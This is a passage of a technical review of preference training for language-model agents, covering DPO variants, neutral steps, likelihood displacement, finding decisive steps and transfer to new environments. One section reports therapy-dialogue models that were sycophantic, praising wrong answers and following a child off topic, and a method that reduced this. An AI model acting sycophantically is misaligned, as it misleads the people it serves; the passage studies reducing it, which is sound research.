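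A second measurement shows that the gate closes for many pairs in practice. Sasaki and Sato added up each pair's gate values over three passes through 1,000 pairs. The top 10% of pairs accounted for 52% of the total in the Llama model and 44% in the Mistral model. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly soon stop contributing, even if its reason is wrong.

### Tests in dialogue and on phones

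The closest test of the derivation comes from dialogue. Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *TD-DPO*, trained models to play the therapist in exercises for autistic children. The models tended to be sycophantic, for example by praising a wrong answer or following the child off topic. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to rewrite replies with as few changes as possible, which produced 912 preference pairs.

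TD-DPO reweights the tokens in the dispreferred reply, doubling the weight of those that differ between the two replies and halving the weight of those that appear in both. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B on 182 test dialogues, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. SimPO is a variant of DPO that averages log-probability over the length of a reply and has no reference policy.

| Training | Replies without sycophancy (%) | Average length (tokens) | Repeated phrases (%) |
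|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 58.2 | 9.5 | 1.0 |
| DPO | 86.8 | 17.8 | 4.1 |
| SimPO | 77.5 | 7.9 | 0.4 |
| TD-DPO | 92.3 | 7.8 | 0.3 |

Lai, Lai and colleagues then measured how much training had changed the probability of each token in the reference replies. DPO changed the probabilities of the tokens common to both replies more than TD-DPO did, which fits the derivation, but the two methods changed those of the differing tokens by about the same amount. Unlike the routine actions in the kitchen table, the common tokens therefore did not crowd out the preference, but DPO did cause more unwanted change outside the differing tokens.

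The longer and more repetitive replies under DPO may have another cause. The preferred replies in the training data averaged 16.3 characters and the dispreferred ones 12.8, so DPO could have learned from this incidental difference that longer is better. SimPO, which corrects for length but does not treat common tokens differently, also avoided the repetition.

As a side effect, TD-DPO's weights also cause training to raise the probability of tokens that both replies share at the start. These tokens count fully in the preferred reply and half in the other, so they no longer cancel. The method thus combines lower weights with mild imitation, and these results can't show which of the two helped.

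For agents, the best evidence comes from *Mobile GUI Agent Privacy Personalization with Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026), which studies agents that operate phone apps for users who put privacy first and users who put convenience first. Annotators completed each of 151 tasks both ways, so the preference is about how the agent does the task. The trajectories average about 27 steps, and only a few of these, such as refusing a permission, show which kind of user the agent is serving.

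Their method, TIPO, compares the trajectories position by position and fills gaps in the shorter one with a "no action" placeholder. It weights each position by how much the two actions differ in a rule-based privacy score. An ordinary tap gets a weight of zero. TIPO also ignores positions where the preferred trajectory has only a placeholder. The table shows results for the weighting and this exclusion, separately and together. Compliance measures how closely the agent's privacy-related behaviour matches that of a human acting as the same user.

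| Training | Steps matching the human's (%) | Compliance | Tasks with clearly different behaviour for the two users (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 65.2 | 36.9 | 59.3 |
| DPO | 65.3 | 31.9 | 59.3 |
| DPO, ignoring placeholders | 65.3 | 35.5 | 59.3 |
| DPO, weighted by privacy score | 65.6 | 38.9 | 63.0 |
| TIPO (both changes) | 65.6 | 46.2 | 66.7 |

Compliance was lower after plain DPO than after imitation. Weighting the steps raised compliance by 7 points, or by nearly 11 when placeholders had already been removed, without reducing the match on ordinary steps. This is the most direct evidence that neutral steps weaken an agent's learning about conduct.

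However, the test is small, and the percentages in the last column correspond to 16, 17 and 18 tasks out of 27. The training weights and the compliance score are also based on similar rules about privacy-related actions, which favours TIPO. The placeholders are a problem only when trajectories are compared position by position, since the ordinary trajectory loss sums each trajectory separately and needs no padding.

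### When preferred actions lose probability

DPO widens the gap in log-probability between the preferred and rejected behaviours, and this gap can grow while both become less likely. Suppose the agent asks about the letter 20% of the time, throws it away 70% of the time and puts it in a drawer 10% of the time. If training lowers asking to 10% and throwing away to 5%, the gap grows by about 1.9, but the agent now puts the letter in a drawer 85% of the time.

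Early in 2024, Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues reported this effect in *Smaug*, where they found it in pairs that differ by only a few tokens. Their remedy, DPO-Positive, adds a penalty whenever the preferred text becomes less probable than it was under the reference policy. Later that year, in *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues called the problem "likelihood displacement" and proved that it arises when the model's internal representations of the two behaviours are similar. They note that almost any displacement is catastrophic when only a few responses are correct. Agents are often in that position, because most actions available on a web page are wrong.

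An update aimed at one text also affects similar texts. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), one training step on a single pair also raised the probability of reworded versions of the preferred reply. The paper suggests that this effect may cause displacement, because lowering the probability of the dispreferred reply can also lower that of the preferred reply if the two are similar.

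The effect is easy to reproduce. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that ordinary DPO sharply lowered the likelihood of both preferred and dispreferred replies on test data. Sasaki and Sato tracked GPT-2 Medium through 1,000 training passes over 100 pairs, far more passes than developers normally use. The average log-probability of preferred replies fell from −247 to −308, and that of dispreferred replies fell from −259 to −437, widening the gap between them elevenfold.

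Repeated actions can produce the same effect. In the last row of the table for the kitchen example, a routine action has a probability of 80% after asking and 20% after discarding. A small reduction in the general tendency $s$ lowers the two log-probabilities at rates of 0.2 and 0.8, so the margin grows at a rate of 0.6. Training would therefore make the agent less inclined to wipe the table in either case.

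### Dilution and erosion in structured output

Fodeh and colleagues studied both problems in models that extract information from text and write it as structured records. One task uses messages between patients and clinicians, and the other uses scientific papers. A wrong record may contain a single wrong label among hundreds of correct brackets, field names and quotations, which makes it similar to an agent's trajectory with few decision points.

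"Gradient dilution" refers to updates spent on tokens that don't affect whether the record is correct. Only 20% of the tokens in the clinical records and 13% in the scientific ones determine correctness. "Preferred-token erosion" is the loss of probability on correct tokens while the total margin improves. It is especially harmful for rare labels, which already had low probability.

TAB-PO keeps the DPO loss and adds an imitation term called a barrier. The barrier applies only to tokens in the preferred record that the model currently gives a probability below 87%. The table shows how each method changed the accuracy score (F1, out of 100) compared with SFT, averaged over six models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

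| Training after SFT | Main labels in clinical messages | Relations in scientific papers |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| DPO-Positive | −0.3 | +1.4 |
| TAB-PO | +4.5 | +7.9 |

DPO-Positive, which penalises drops in the probability of the preferred text as a whole, did little better than DPO. The summed log-probability of hundreds of tokens can stay level while the probabilities of a few important tokens fall, so penalising drops on each token makes more sense here.

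Fodeh and colleagues also tracked which tokens the updates affected during training. With DPO and its variants, a visible part of the updates went to brackets, field names and other routine tokens, while TAB-PO's updates were concentrated on the tokens that determine correctness. The barrier also acted mostly on those tokens, particularly early in training, and the margin kept growing. Part of this pattern follows from the method's design, because the barrier adds gradient wherever the model's confidence is low.

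The results therefore support protecting uncertain tokens, but they don't establish that dilution was the main problem. None of the six DPO-type methods in the comparison adds an ordinary SFT anchor, so much of the improvement could come from additional imitation. One of the paper's experiments is also hard to explain. Lowering the threshold from 87% to 25%, so that the barrier protected only very unlikely tokens, reduced a 3-billion-parameter model's score on clinical labels from 80.5 to 61.6, below plain DPO's 74.8.

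### Neutral steps as lessons in routine work

A step can be irrelevant to the preference and still be worth imitating. If the expert opens cupboards more reliably than the agent, the preferred trajectory contains useful examples of opening cupboards, even though nobody preferred it for that reason.

Pan and colleagues show that DPO is close to SFT on the preferred replies when those replies are fixed, the dispreferred ones come from the model as it trains, and $\beta$ is small. The gradient of log-probability averages to zero over a model's own outputs, so with a small $\beta$ the dispreferred replies have little effect on average.

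Experiments with an 8-billion-parameter model and chat data from UltraFeedback confirmed this. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of general conversation, DPO of this kind scored 37.6% and continued SFT scored 35.8%. On four other tests, the two were within a point of each other. In another experiment, the worst reply to each prompt was kept as the dispreferred one while the preferred reply was improved in four stages, and the AlpacaEval score rose from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the best reply was kept as the preferred one and the dispreferred reply was varied, the score stayed between 33.6% and 36.5%.

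ETO and similar methods pair an expert's trajectory with the agent's own attempt, so some of their improvement may come from imitating the expert at neutral steps. That would be a reason to keep those steps, but the agent also picks up the expert's phrasing and other incidental habits, and ATLAS got better results from imitating a selected 30% of steps than from imitating all of them. The chat experiments compared complete replies, so they can't show how much any single step contributes.

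### How sparse contrast depends on neutral steps

Sparse contrast removes neutral steps from the loss, but the agent still has to carry them out. To reach the letter at step 9, the kitchen agent must first complete seven neutral steps. If it gets each one right 95% of the time, it reaches that step in only 70% of attempts. Training at the decision points can't raise that figure, so the reference policy must already be good at routine work. This is one reason methods such as Critical Step Optimization start from an agent that has learned by imitation.

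The agent can also get worse at routine work. In theory, the best policy matches the reference policy at neutral steps, but the DPO loss measures drift only at the histories in the data, and a sparse dataset contains none from neutral steps. Since all steps depend on the same parameters, training the agent strongly to ask about letters may also make it ask about sweet wrappers. Training on a neutral step where the agent bins a wrapper without asking would prevent this. If both trajectories in a comparison share that step, its terms cancel in the loss, so the agent would learn from it only by imitation.

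Finally, the label on a sparse pair is correct only if the steps that follow don't decide the preference. Later steps can distort the comparison, but earlier ones can't, because both actions follow the same history. Suppose two attempts separate at step 4, where one agent asks about the earphones and the other throws them away. Later, the first agent throws the letter away and the second asks about it. If the owner cares more about the letter, the second attempt is better overall, but a developer who uses that preference to label step 4 teaches the agent to throw earphones away. The steps after a decision point must be neutral, or the label must judge the action itself.

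### Four remedies

The remedies for these problems address different kinds of neutral step:

| Remedy | Repeated actions | Incidental differences | Loss of probability on preferred actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking or lower weights | Removed or reduced | Removed if recognised | Still possible |
| Single-action pairs | Absent | Only within the action's text | Still possible |
| SFT anchor | Still in the margin | Imitated | Counteracted |
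| Matched attempts | Still in the margin | Fewer, or balanced | Still possible |

Masking leaves a token in the text that the model reads but removes its score from the margin. Saini and colleagues mask the most frequent tokens, such as "the", "in" and commas, arguing that they carry little information about the preference. To test this, they gave parts of replies to an existing reward model. It agreed with human preferences 51.7% of the time when given only the frequent tokens, which is barely above chance. This rose to 61.4% when it was given only the remaining tokens, compared with 67.8% for complete replies. Masking the frequent tokens raised a Qwen model's AlpacaEval score from 49.7% to 52.8%, but made less difference on two other tests.

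Choosing which words to mask by their frequency is risky for agents, because the masked words include "on" and "in", and turning a tap on differs from turning it off by one short word. There is no need to guess which words are neutral when the neutral material is a separate type of output. *Step-Audio-AQAA* (2025) describes a model that replies in a mix of text and speech. Applying DPO to all tokens put the text and speech out of sync, so the developers excluded the speech tokens from the loss.

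Masking can also remove too much. In the therapy dialogues, performance declined when Lai, Lai and colleagues reduced the weight of common tokens almost to zero. They suggest that these tokens help keep the model stable.

Single-action pairs avoid repeated actions and give each decision point its own label, whereas a masked trajectory pair still has one label for steps 4 and 9 together. The wording of the action and its reasoning remains, and Chen and Yuille's filter for equivalent actions only partly removes it.

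An SFT anchor leaves the margin unchanged, but it is the only remedy here that can teach routine work. IPR and Agentic-DPO both did much worse without one, which suggests that falling probability is at least as serious a problem as dilution. However, an anchor does not distinguish useful actions from habits.

With matched attempts, the developer chooses pairs that differ only in the choice in question. Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026) point out in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* that, in mathematical reasoning, if a good strategy with careless arithmetic loses to a poor strategy with careful arithmetic, the pair pushes the model towards the wrong strategy. They therefore train the model first on comparisons between the best strategy for each problem and the alternatives, then on comparisons between better and worse solutions that follow the same strategy. Across seven models,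 the rate of choosing the best strategy rose from 35–46% to 68–78%.

Their first stage doesn't fully separate strategy from execution, because they judge each strategy by a single solution, and a good strategy can still lose through an arithmetic mistake. An agent developer faces the same difficulty when the agent asks about the letter in one attempt but leaves the floor dirty. Comparing attempts that leave the floor equally clean would isolate the choice to ask about the letter, but finding such pairs takes many attempts. A single-action pair at step 9 isolates that choice directly, and an anchor that also covers the routine steps would help the agent keep its ability to sweep.

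## How few steps decide an outcome, and how well they can be found

Sparse contrast makes sense only if few steps decide the result and a developer can find them with reasonable effort. Both conditions are hard to check, because many wrong actions only make success less likely or add a few extra steps, rather than ruin the attempt.

### How often an agent recovers from a wrong action

Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Exposure Bias in Skill-Augmented Language Model Agents*, measured recovery in ALFWorld. They took 185 states from 64 successful attempts and continued from each state twice, once starting with the correct action (the one from the successful attempt) and once with a competing action that was possible there and related to the task. If the task was to heat food, the competing action might be opening the microwave before finding the food. After that first action,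 the agent, based on Qwen3.5-9B, carried on alone.

The paper mainly studies whether repeating a word in an agent's instructions sways its choices. To test this, the experiment used six versions of the instructions, which were given as text or images and mentioned a word linked to the competing action 0, 4 or 8 times.

| Instructions | Mentions | Success after correct action (%) | Success after competing action (%) | Extra steps after competing action, when both succeeded |
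|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0 | 30.3 | 28.1 | 2.5 |
| Text | 4 | 40.5 | 30.3 | 3.0 |
| Text | 8 | 34.1 | 26.5 | 1.4 |
| Images | 0 | 25.4 | 31.4 | 2.2 |
| Images | 4 | 41.1 | 31.4 | 3.4 |
| Images | 8 | 39.5 | 31.9 | 1.6 |

In the version with text and no mentions, the agent succeeded after both actions in 25 states, only after the correct action in 31, only after the competing action in 27, and after neither in 102. The competing action also led to success in 45% of the states where the correct one did. Across all six versions, the figure is 47%.

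The choice of action changed the result in 58 of the 185 states, but almost half of those changes favoured the competing action. Many of them probably came from chance differences later in the attempt. The competing action also wasn't always a mistake, since Yang and colleagues required only that it differ from the original.

Across the six versions, success averaged 35% after the correct action and 30% after the competing one. This 5-point gap could mean that one step in twenty decides the outcome and the rest have no effect, or that every step has a small effect. One continuation per action isn't enough to distinguish these cases. Mistakes in ALFWorld are also usually reversible, since an agent can put an object back or close a door it has opened, whereas an agent that sends a customer the wrong refund can't undo it.

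### Forks between passing and failing attempts

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Tasteful Agent*, looked at larger decisions, such as which of two designs to implement. They collected 2,677 attempts at software tasks and 1,132 at AI research tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol then searched these for forks, points where the agent could plausibly have gone in either of two directions. It used two kinds of evidence:

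- *Parallel attempts.* One attempt at a task passed and another failed. The fork is where they took different approaches, and the passing attempt's direction counts as better.
- *Detours.* Within a single attempt, the agent took one direction, hit an observed failure and switched to another that worked. The later direction counts as better.

Pan, Liu and colleagues used four other models to help filter the results. They dropped a fork if all four models could guess the better direction from the two descriptions alone, or if any of them disagreed with the label after reading the full record. This left 502 of 4,657 candidates.

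Detours account for 330 of the 502. In these, the agent made a clear mistake but still completed the task, so Critical Step Optimization (CSO), which starts from failed attempts, would exclude them. The proportion reflects how the researchers searched and does not estimate how often agents recover.

For parallel attempts, the label is based on one passing and one failing run, and later work may have caused the difference in outcome. The models' agreement is weak evidence here, because the prompt told them which attempt had passed. A human review is more convincing. Two people each judged 100 forks after seeing how the attempts continued, with the option to say that the choice didn't explain the result. They expressed a clear preference in 172 of 200 judgements, and 170 of those matched the label.

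Fourteen models then had to pick the better direction from the task and the history alone. An answer counted only if the model gave it with the two options in either order, so guessing would score 25%. GPT-5.6 Sol did best with 59.7%, although it had also written the questions. GPT-5.5 scored 59.5%. Accuracy depended heavily on when the deciding evidence appears:

| What justifies the better direction | Forks | Mean accuracy (%) |
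|---|---|---|
| A fact already in the history | 158 | 62.3 |
| Several hints in the history | 219 | 42.9 |
| The next observation | 56 | 31.5 |
| A further check or more work | 69 | 21.0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy changed by only 0.2 points between its lowest and highest reasoning settings. A process reward model that scores an action before its consequences appear probably has the same difficulty, which is a reason to judge steps after the attempt has ended.

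These decisions seem to affect results. On 41 software tasks, an agent based on Qwen3.6-27B succeeded 14.6% of the time by itself and 39.0% with notes that named the better direction at each fork. When a model trained on forks from other tasks wrote the notes, the agent succeeded 33.7% of the time. The software tasks in the collection have about 2.5 forks each, so a few decisions can make a large difference. But the forks came from earlier attempts at the same tasks, so the notes could also give the agent information learned from those attempts. In one task, the better direction was to copy five fields separately instead of a whole block, because a hidden test compared the fields exactly.

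### What five rollouts can show

Researchers often use five rollouts to estimate the value of an action. If the true success rate is $p$ and there are $n$ rollouts, the standard error of the measured rate is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $n = 5$, the standard error is 0.22. When two such actions are compared, their variances add, so the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{0.05 + 0.05} = 0.32$. Two equally good actions will therefore often appear to differ by 0.2 or 0.4. Reducing the standard error of the difference to 0.1 would take 50 rollouts per action.

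A high threshold keeps out most false alarms but also misses real decision points. Suppose the expert's action must lead to at least three more successes out of five than the agent's action, as in IPR's ALFWorld experiments. A neutral step, where both actions succeed half the time, passes in 5.5% of cases. But if the expert's action truly succeeds 80% of the time and the agent's 40%, the step passes in only 38% of cases.

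CSO has a different problem, because it accepts a step if any alternative leads to success. Suppose the agent succeeds 20% of the time from some state, whatever it does there. The chance that at least one of five branches succeeds is

$$1 - 0.8^5 = 0.67$$

A neutral step can thus pass as decisive two times out of three. If 10 steps in 100 were decisive and all of them passed, about 60 of the 90 neutral steps would also pass, and 86% of the selected steps would be neutral. Pairs from the neutral steps would teach the agent the expert's habits. CSO's real error rate should be lower, because its scorer rejects many steps and alternatives before any rollout. Checking with rollouts improved the trained agent, but one successful branch doesn't prove that a step was decisive.

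The correction is to return to the same state, repeat the agent's original action five times as well, and subtract its success rate. At the neutral step, both rates average 20%, so the expected difference is zero. With so few rollouts, a neutral step can still pass by chance. If a step passes whenever some alternative succeeds and the original action fails all five times, this happens in 22% of cases. Requiring a lead of at least three successes lowers this to 2%.

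Li and colleagues describe no such control for CSO. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) includes one in its test of how well models diagnose failures. The failures come from agents doing back-office work for a simulated online shop, such as paying refunds and recalling products. Canale and Soulis began with 78 failures on tasks that an agent had failed in at least two of three attempts. They discarded 16 of these because the agent succeeded more than 20% of the time when it repeated its first irreversible action and continued.

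In the remaining 62, repeating the first irreversible action led to success 3.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for repeating an action at a random step. The control therefore has to use the same step as the correction. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) mentions another diagnostic method, AED, that also retries the original action where the environment allows it.

Each of 13 models then read the failed runs and proposed one replacement action per run. The best model's corrections raised success by 51 points over the control. These runs averaged 66 steps, so replacing a single action can often turn a long failed run into a success, at least when the failure is consistent.

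However, a failed run may be correctable at more than one step. In one run of 44 steps, an email to a customer was missing or incomplete. Nine models wrote a new email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in at least four of five rollouts, compared with one of five for the original action. Two models instead had the agent look up an order at step 34, which raised success from none to three of five. Another changed a refund at step 42, which lowered success from three of five to none.

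### Four ways to mark a decision point

Because rollouts are expensive, developers also use cheaper markers: the agent's own uncertainty, the opinion of a judge, or a correction that the agent proposes itself. These markers fail on different steps:

| Step | Uncertainty | Judge | Rollouts with a control | Correction against a reference solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent discards the letter 99% of the time, and the kitchen ends up tidy | Missed | Found if the judge knows the rule | Missed | Found if the reference asks the owner |
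| Agent sweeps first or wipes first, with equal probability | Selected | Usually ignored | Usually ignored | May be selected if the reference differs |
| Agent opens the wrong product page but can go back | Depends on its confidence | Depends on the definition | Selected if it often fails to go back | Probably selected |

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, $H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$, where $p_j$ is the probability of option $j$. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured it for over a million tokens in a model's solutions to competition mathematics. Half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20% were above 0.672, which is slightly less than the entropy of an even choice between two words. High-entropy tokens were often words such as "however", "wait" and "suppose", where the reasoning can change direction.

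Wang and colleagues then limited reinforcement learning to the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. Compared with training on all tokens, an 8-billion-parameter model did about as well, and a 32-billion-parameter model scored 8 and 11 points higher on two sets of competition problems. Training on the other 80% worked much worse. This is good evidence that useful learning can come from few tokens, but the experiment concerns reasoning, where no environment responds between one token and the next.

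Entropy also measures how uncertain the agent is at a step, which can differ from how much the step affects the outcome. If the kitchen agent discards the letter 99% of the time and asks 1% of the time, the entropy of that choice is 0.06, far below the threshold. An even choice between sweeping and wiping has an entropy of 0.69 and would be selected. Selecting steps by entropy therefore misses confident mistakes, which most need correcting. A fair test would intervene at every step, including those with low uncertainty, as *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) does with agents.

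A judge, whether a person or a language model, needs a definition of a "decisive" step, and papers define it differently. Under the instructions in *SearchAuditor* (2026), the judge picks the earliest step that set the agent on the wrong path, even if the agent could still have recovered. *AgentAtlas* (2026) uses the first decision that introduces an unrecoverable error. *CRISP* (2026) identifies helpful steps instead, and counts a step only if the smallest chain of evidence for the answer requires it. Suppose a search agent wrongly rules out a candidate at step 3, then ignores a page at step 8 that would have corrected the mistake. Step 3 is decisive under the *SearchAuditor* definition, but step 8 may be decisive under the *AgentAtlas* one.

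Judges also make plain errors. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) cites an accuracy of about 14% for the best language models at naming the decisive step in Who&When, a collection of failures by teams of agents. Some of these misses may be harmless, since a different step can be an equally good place to intervene. In the online-shop test, pairs of models chose the same step 62% of the time, but how often a model agreed with the majority correlated only loosely (0.43) with how well its corrections worked.

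Rollouts test a step's effect directly by running the agent onward from it, but they can still identify the wrong step. Suppose step 2 is irrelevant and the agent makes a fatal mistake at step 9 half the time. If we restart a failed attempt at step 2, it will succeed half the time, because the agent gets another chance at step 9. Shah avoids this by choosing the latest step at which deciding again still helps, which here is step 9. Another solution is to compare these rollouts with a control set that repeats the original action at step 2, because the agent gets the same second chance at step 9 in both sets.

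A control doesn't help when a failure requires two mistakes together, as when an agent copies a figure wrongly and then skips the check. Correcting either mistake prevents the failure, so each appears fully responsible. Shah divides the responsibility using Shapley values, which average a step's effect over many combinations of the other steps, some held fixed and some decided again. In a simulated case of this kind, the two steps received 0.44 and 0.45, and an irrelevant step received almost nothing. Dividing responsibility matters for counting decisive steps, but both corrections are worth learning in training.

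Rollouts also become less reliable if the environment doesn't return to the same state. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) gave some replayed steps a different output in an experiment with software agents, and the trained agents' performance gradually declined. A second rollout recovered 0.4 to 0.6 points of the decline. More rollouts average out random differences, but not an error that always shifts results in the same direction.

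**Self-proposed corrections.** In *InT*, a 4-billion-parameter model that has failed a mathematics problem compares its solution with a reference solution, lists the faulty steps and writes a replacement for the first one. The table shows how many problems the model could then solve at least once, out of 334 that it had failed in all 128 attempts.

| Starting point | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 40 |
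| The steps before the first error | 31 |
| The same steps plus the original faulty step | 29 |
| The same steps plus a correction written without the reference | 47 |
| The same steps plus a correction written with the reference | 80 |
| The same steps plus a correction by a 30-billion-parameter model, with the reference | 101 |

The third row is the control that CSO lacks, and the corrections clearly outperform it. The paper also reports that the average success rate rose from 0.07% to 1.56%, but the lower figure is inconsistent with the stated 32 rollouts per problem, since 29 solved problems would require a rate of at least 0.27%. The first two rows provide no evidence that the steps before the marked error helped. In some solutions, the real mistake may have come before the step the model marked.

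For training, *InT* keeps a correction if at least one of 32 rollouts from it succeeds, and 1,076 of 4,048 corrections passed. This filter doesn't account for the control. If the 334 problems are typical, about a third of the corrections that passed might have done so by luck. The model is trained to imitate its own earlier steps and the correction, then trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. It averaged 34.9% on four test sets, compared with 32.0% for reinforcement learning alone and 25.1% before training. These averages exclude the training problems, which the paper's own averages include.

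The method needs a reference solution, but most agent tasks have more than one. An expert trajectory could serve as the reference, but the method might then treat harmless differences from the expert as mistakes, as in Agentic-DPO.

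## Whether the learned preference carries over to new rooms, objects and tools

An agent that has learned to ask about earphones and letters in its training kitchens will later work in other homes, among objects its developers never thought of. Whether it still asks may depend on what has changed:

- *New layout.* The letter lies in a different room, among different cupboards.
- *New object.* The agent finds a watch or a child's drawing instead of a letter.
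- *New action names.* The command for asking the owner is now `contact_owner` instead of `message_user`.
- *New task type.* The agent has to pack a suitcase instead of tidying.
- *New domain.* The agent clears out a shared folder and finds someone else's files.

Researchers often use "unseen" to cover several kinds of change, and they don't all use it in the same way. In the usual version of ALFWorld, the unseen tasks take place in new rooms. *NeSyPr* (2025) divides ALFWorld differently, so its unseen tasks are entirely new. LangR, another household benchmark, tests new wording and new behaviour separately. *Think Twice, Act Once* (2026) explains that the wording test rephrases familiar instructions, while the behaviour test might ask for every object of a kind, although the training tasks always said how many to find.

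### What ALFWorld's unseen split changes

Shridhar and colleagues built ALFWorld from 120 rooms and made two test sets. The 140 "seen" tasks repeat combinations of task type, object, destination and room from training, but change the objects' locations, number and appearance. The 134 "unseen" tasks all take place in new rooms with different furniture and layouts. The six task types and the commands are the same as in training.

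The definition of the unseen split does not require new types of object. A task may combine an object and a destination that were never paired as a goal in training, such as putting a watch in a safe. A good score on this split is therefore evidence about new layouts and some new combinations, but not about new objects.

Even the new layouts are less challenging in the text version, which most language-model agents use. That version describes each room with a list such as "drawer 1, shelf 2, fridge 1", so a new kitchen reads much like an old one. The original 2020 agent completed 40% of the seen tasks and 37% of the unseen ones in text. When it had to recognise objects from images and move around in simulated 3D rooms, it completed 19% and 10% respectively.

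Gao and colleagues report results on both splits for hierarchical preference learning (HPL) and the methods they compared it with. The table gives success rates in per cent, and the rates for trained models are averages over three training runs.

| Training | 7B, seen | 7B, unseen | 1.5B, seen | 1.5B, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6 | 45.5 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| Imitation (SFT) | 67.6 | 73.6 | 61.0 | 58.0 |
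| ETO | 72.6 | 77.9 | 65.5 | 66.4 |
| IPR | 73.1 | 78.1 | 65.2 | 66.7 |
| HPL, Fixed-N | 78.3 | 78.9 | 69.5 | 74.4 |
| HPL, Fixed-K | 85.7 | 78.6 | 70.5 | 66.4 |
| HPL, Uncertainty | 83.1 | 83.3 | 74.5 | 64.2 |
| HPL, Semantic | 82.6 | 84.1 | 72.9 | 74.1 |

With the larger model, most methods did better in the new rooms than in the familiar ones. Training can't be the whole reason, because the untrained model already scored 7 points higher on the unseen split. The two splits also contain different proportions of each task type, which favours the unseen split by 1 to 2 points if we apply the 2020 agent's success rates for each type. The rest of the gap may be chance. With about 140 tasks in each split, the difference between scores on the two splits has a standard error of about 5 points, and more training runs on the same tasks don't reduce it.

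A better test of transfer is how much preference training adds to SFT on each split, since both models then face the same tasks. In a 7-billion-parameter model, ETO adds 5.0 points in familiar rooms and 4.2 in new ones, and the semantic version of HPL adds 15.0 and 10.5. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, semantic HPL adds 11.9 and 16.2. What the agent learns from preference pairs therefore seems to carry over to new rooms, with no consistent loss.

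Two ways of grouping steps are exceptions. Fixed-K, which puts three steps in every group, did worse in new rooms with both models, by 7 and 4 points. The uncertainty rule did 10 points worse with the smaller model but not with the larger one. Groups that start halfway through a sub-task may tie their actions to a particular room, though Fixed-N also ignores where sub-tasks begin and shows no such drop. The exceptions may be partly due to chance, but the smaller model completed about 13 fewer unseen tasks with the uncertainty rule than with semantic groups.

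### New names for the same actions

An agent that has memorised its commands can fail when they are reworded in ways that would hardly trouble a person. In *AgentRefine*, Fu, He and colleagues (2025) reworded the commands in ALFWorld and adapted the environment to match. They compared agents based on Llama-3-8B. Two of these, AgentGym and Agent-FLAN, had learned by imitating trajectories from ALFWorld and other environments. The table gives success rates in per cent.

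| Agent | Trained on ALFWorld | Original commands | "clean X with Y" becomes "clean X using Y" | "go to" becomes "move to" | "take X from Y" becomes "from Y take X" | No space before item numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | No | 22.4 | 23.1 | 24.6 | 17.9 | 17.9 |
| AgentGym | Yes | 61.9 | 29.1 | 49.2 | 32.8 | 38.8 |
| Agent-FLAN | Yes | 67.2 | 21.6 | 51.4 | 27.6 | 52.2 |
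| AgentRefine | No | 44.8 | 50.0 | 51.5 | 54.5 | 45.5 |

The first change is from "with" to "using" in the commands for cleaning, heating and cooling. If the 134 test tasks are the usual unseen ones, 75 of them need such a command. Agent-FLAN's success rate fell from 67% to 22%. It would have fallen to about 30% if the agent had failed all 75 and done as well as before on the others. Its progress rate, which also counts partly completed tasks, fell much less, from 79.7% to 58.8%. The agent probably did much of the work correctly before failing at the reworded command.

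The averages published by Fu and colleagues make the effect look slightly larger than it was, because they include a fifth "perturbation" in which the wording stayed the same and the agents trained without any data from the test environments. Over the four real rewordings, Agent-FLAN averaged 38% and AgentGym 37%.

The fifth test is a useful measure of transfer to a new environment. Agent-FLAN, trained without ALFWorld data, completed 1.5% of the tasks. AgentGym, trained without data from ALFWorld and two other environments, completed 5.9%. Both did worse than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the general-purpose version of the same model. In ScienceWorld, Agent-FLAN looked for drawers and countertops, which exist in ALFWorld but not in ScienceWorld.

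AgentRefine trained on up to 64,000 invented trajectories. GPT-4o made up an environment, a task and a set of commands, then played both the environment and an agent that makes mistakes and corrects them. The trained agent reads the mistakes as part of the history, but the imitation loss covers only the correct turns. When Fu and colleagues included the mistakes in the loss, the success rate on ALFWorld fell from 48.5% to 29.9%.

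One experiment in the paper suggests that the agent's robustness does not come from the corrections, although Fu and colleagues credit them for it. In a smaller run with 8,000 trajectories, the agent averaged 48.5% across the original and reworded commands, compared with 48.8% when the trajectories were error-free, and its scores varied no more in the error-free case. With half the data, it averaged 31.0%. The corrections did help in other environments, and success on planning puzzles fell from 21.7% to 11.7% without them. For reworded commands, a large and varied set of training environments seems to matter more. AgentRefine also never trained on ALFWorld, so it had no ALFWorld commands to memorise.

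These agents learned by imitation, but training on preference pairs can also reward the name of a command instead of the decision to use it. Chen and Yuille therefore rewrite each pair in several formats for Agentic-DPO. To test this approach, they altered the tool-use tasks of StableToolBench in nine ways. Two changes, renaming the tools and changing the format, resemble rewrites from training. The other seven, which include reordering arguments, adding irrelevant tools and shortening descriptions, don't appear in training.

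| Training of a 2-billion-parameter model | Related alterations (%) | Alterations absent from training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation (SFT) | 53.2 ± 11.5 | 52.3 ± 15.2 |
| SFT with rewriting | 61.7 ± 25.3 | 61.2 ± 21.9 |
| Agentic-DPO | 89.6 ± 3.6 | 86.9 ± 3.0 |

Agentic-DPO's 2.7-point drop is about as large as the variation between training runs. The hardest alteration was adding irrelevant tools, some with names similar to the right tool's, which gave a score of 84.5%.

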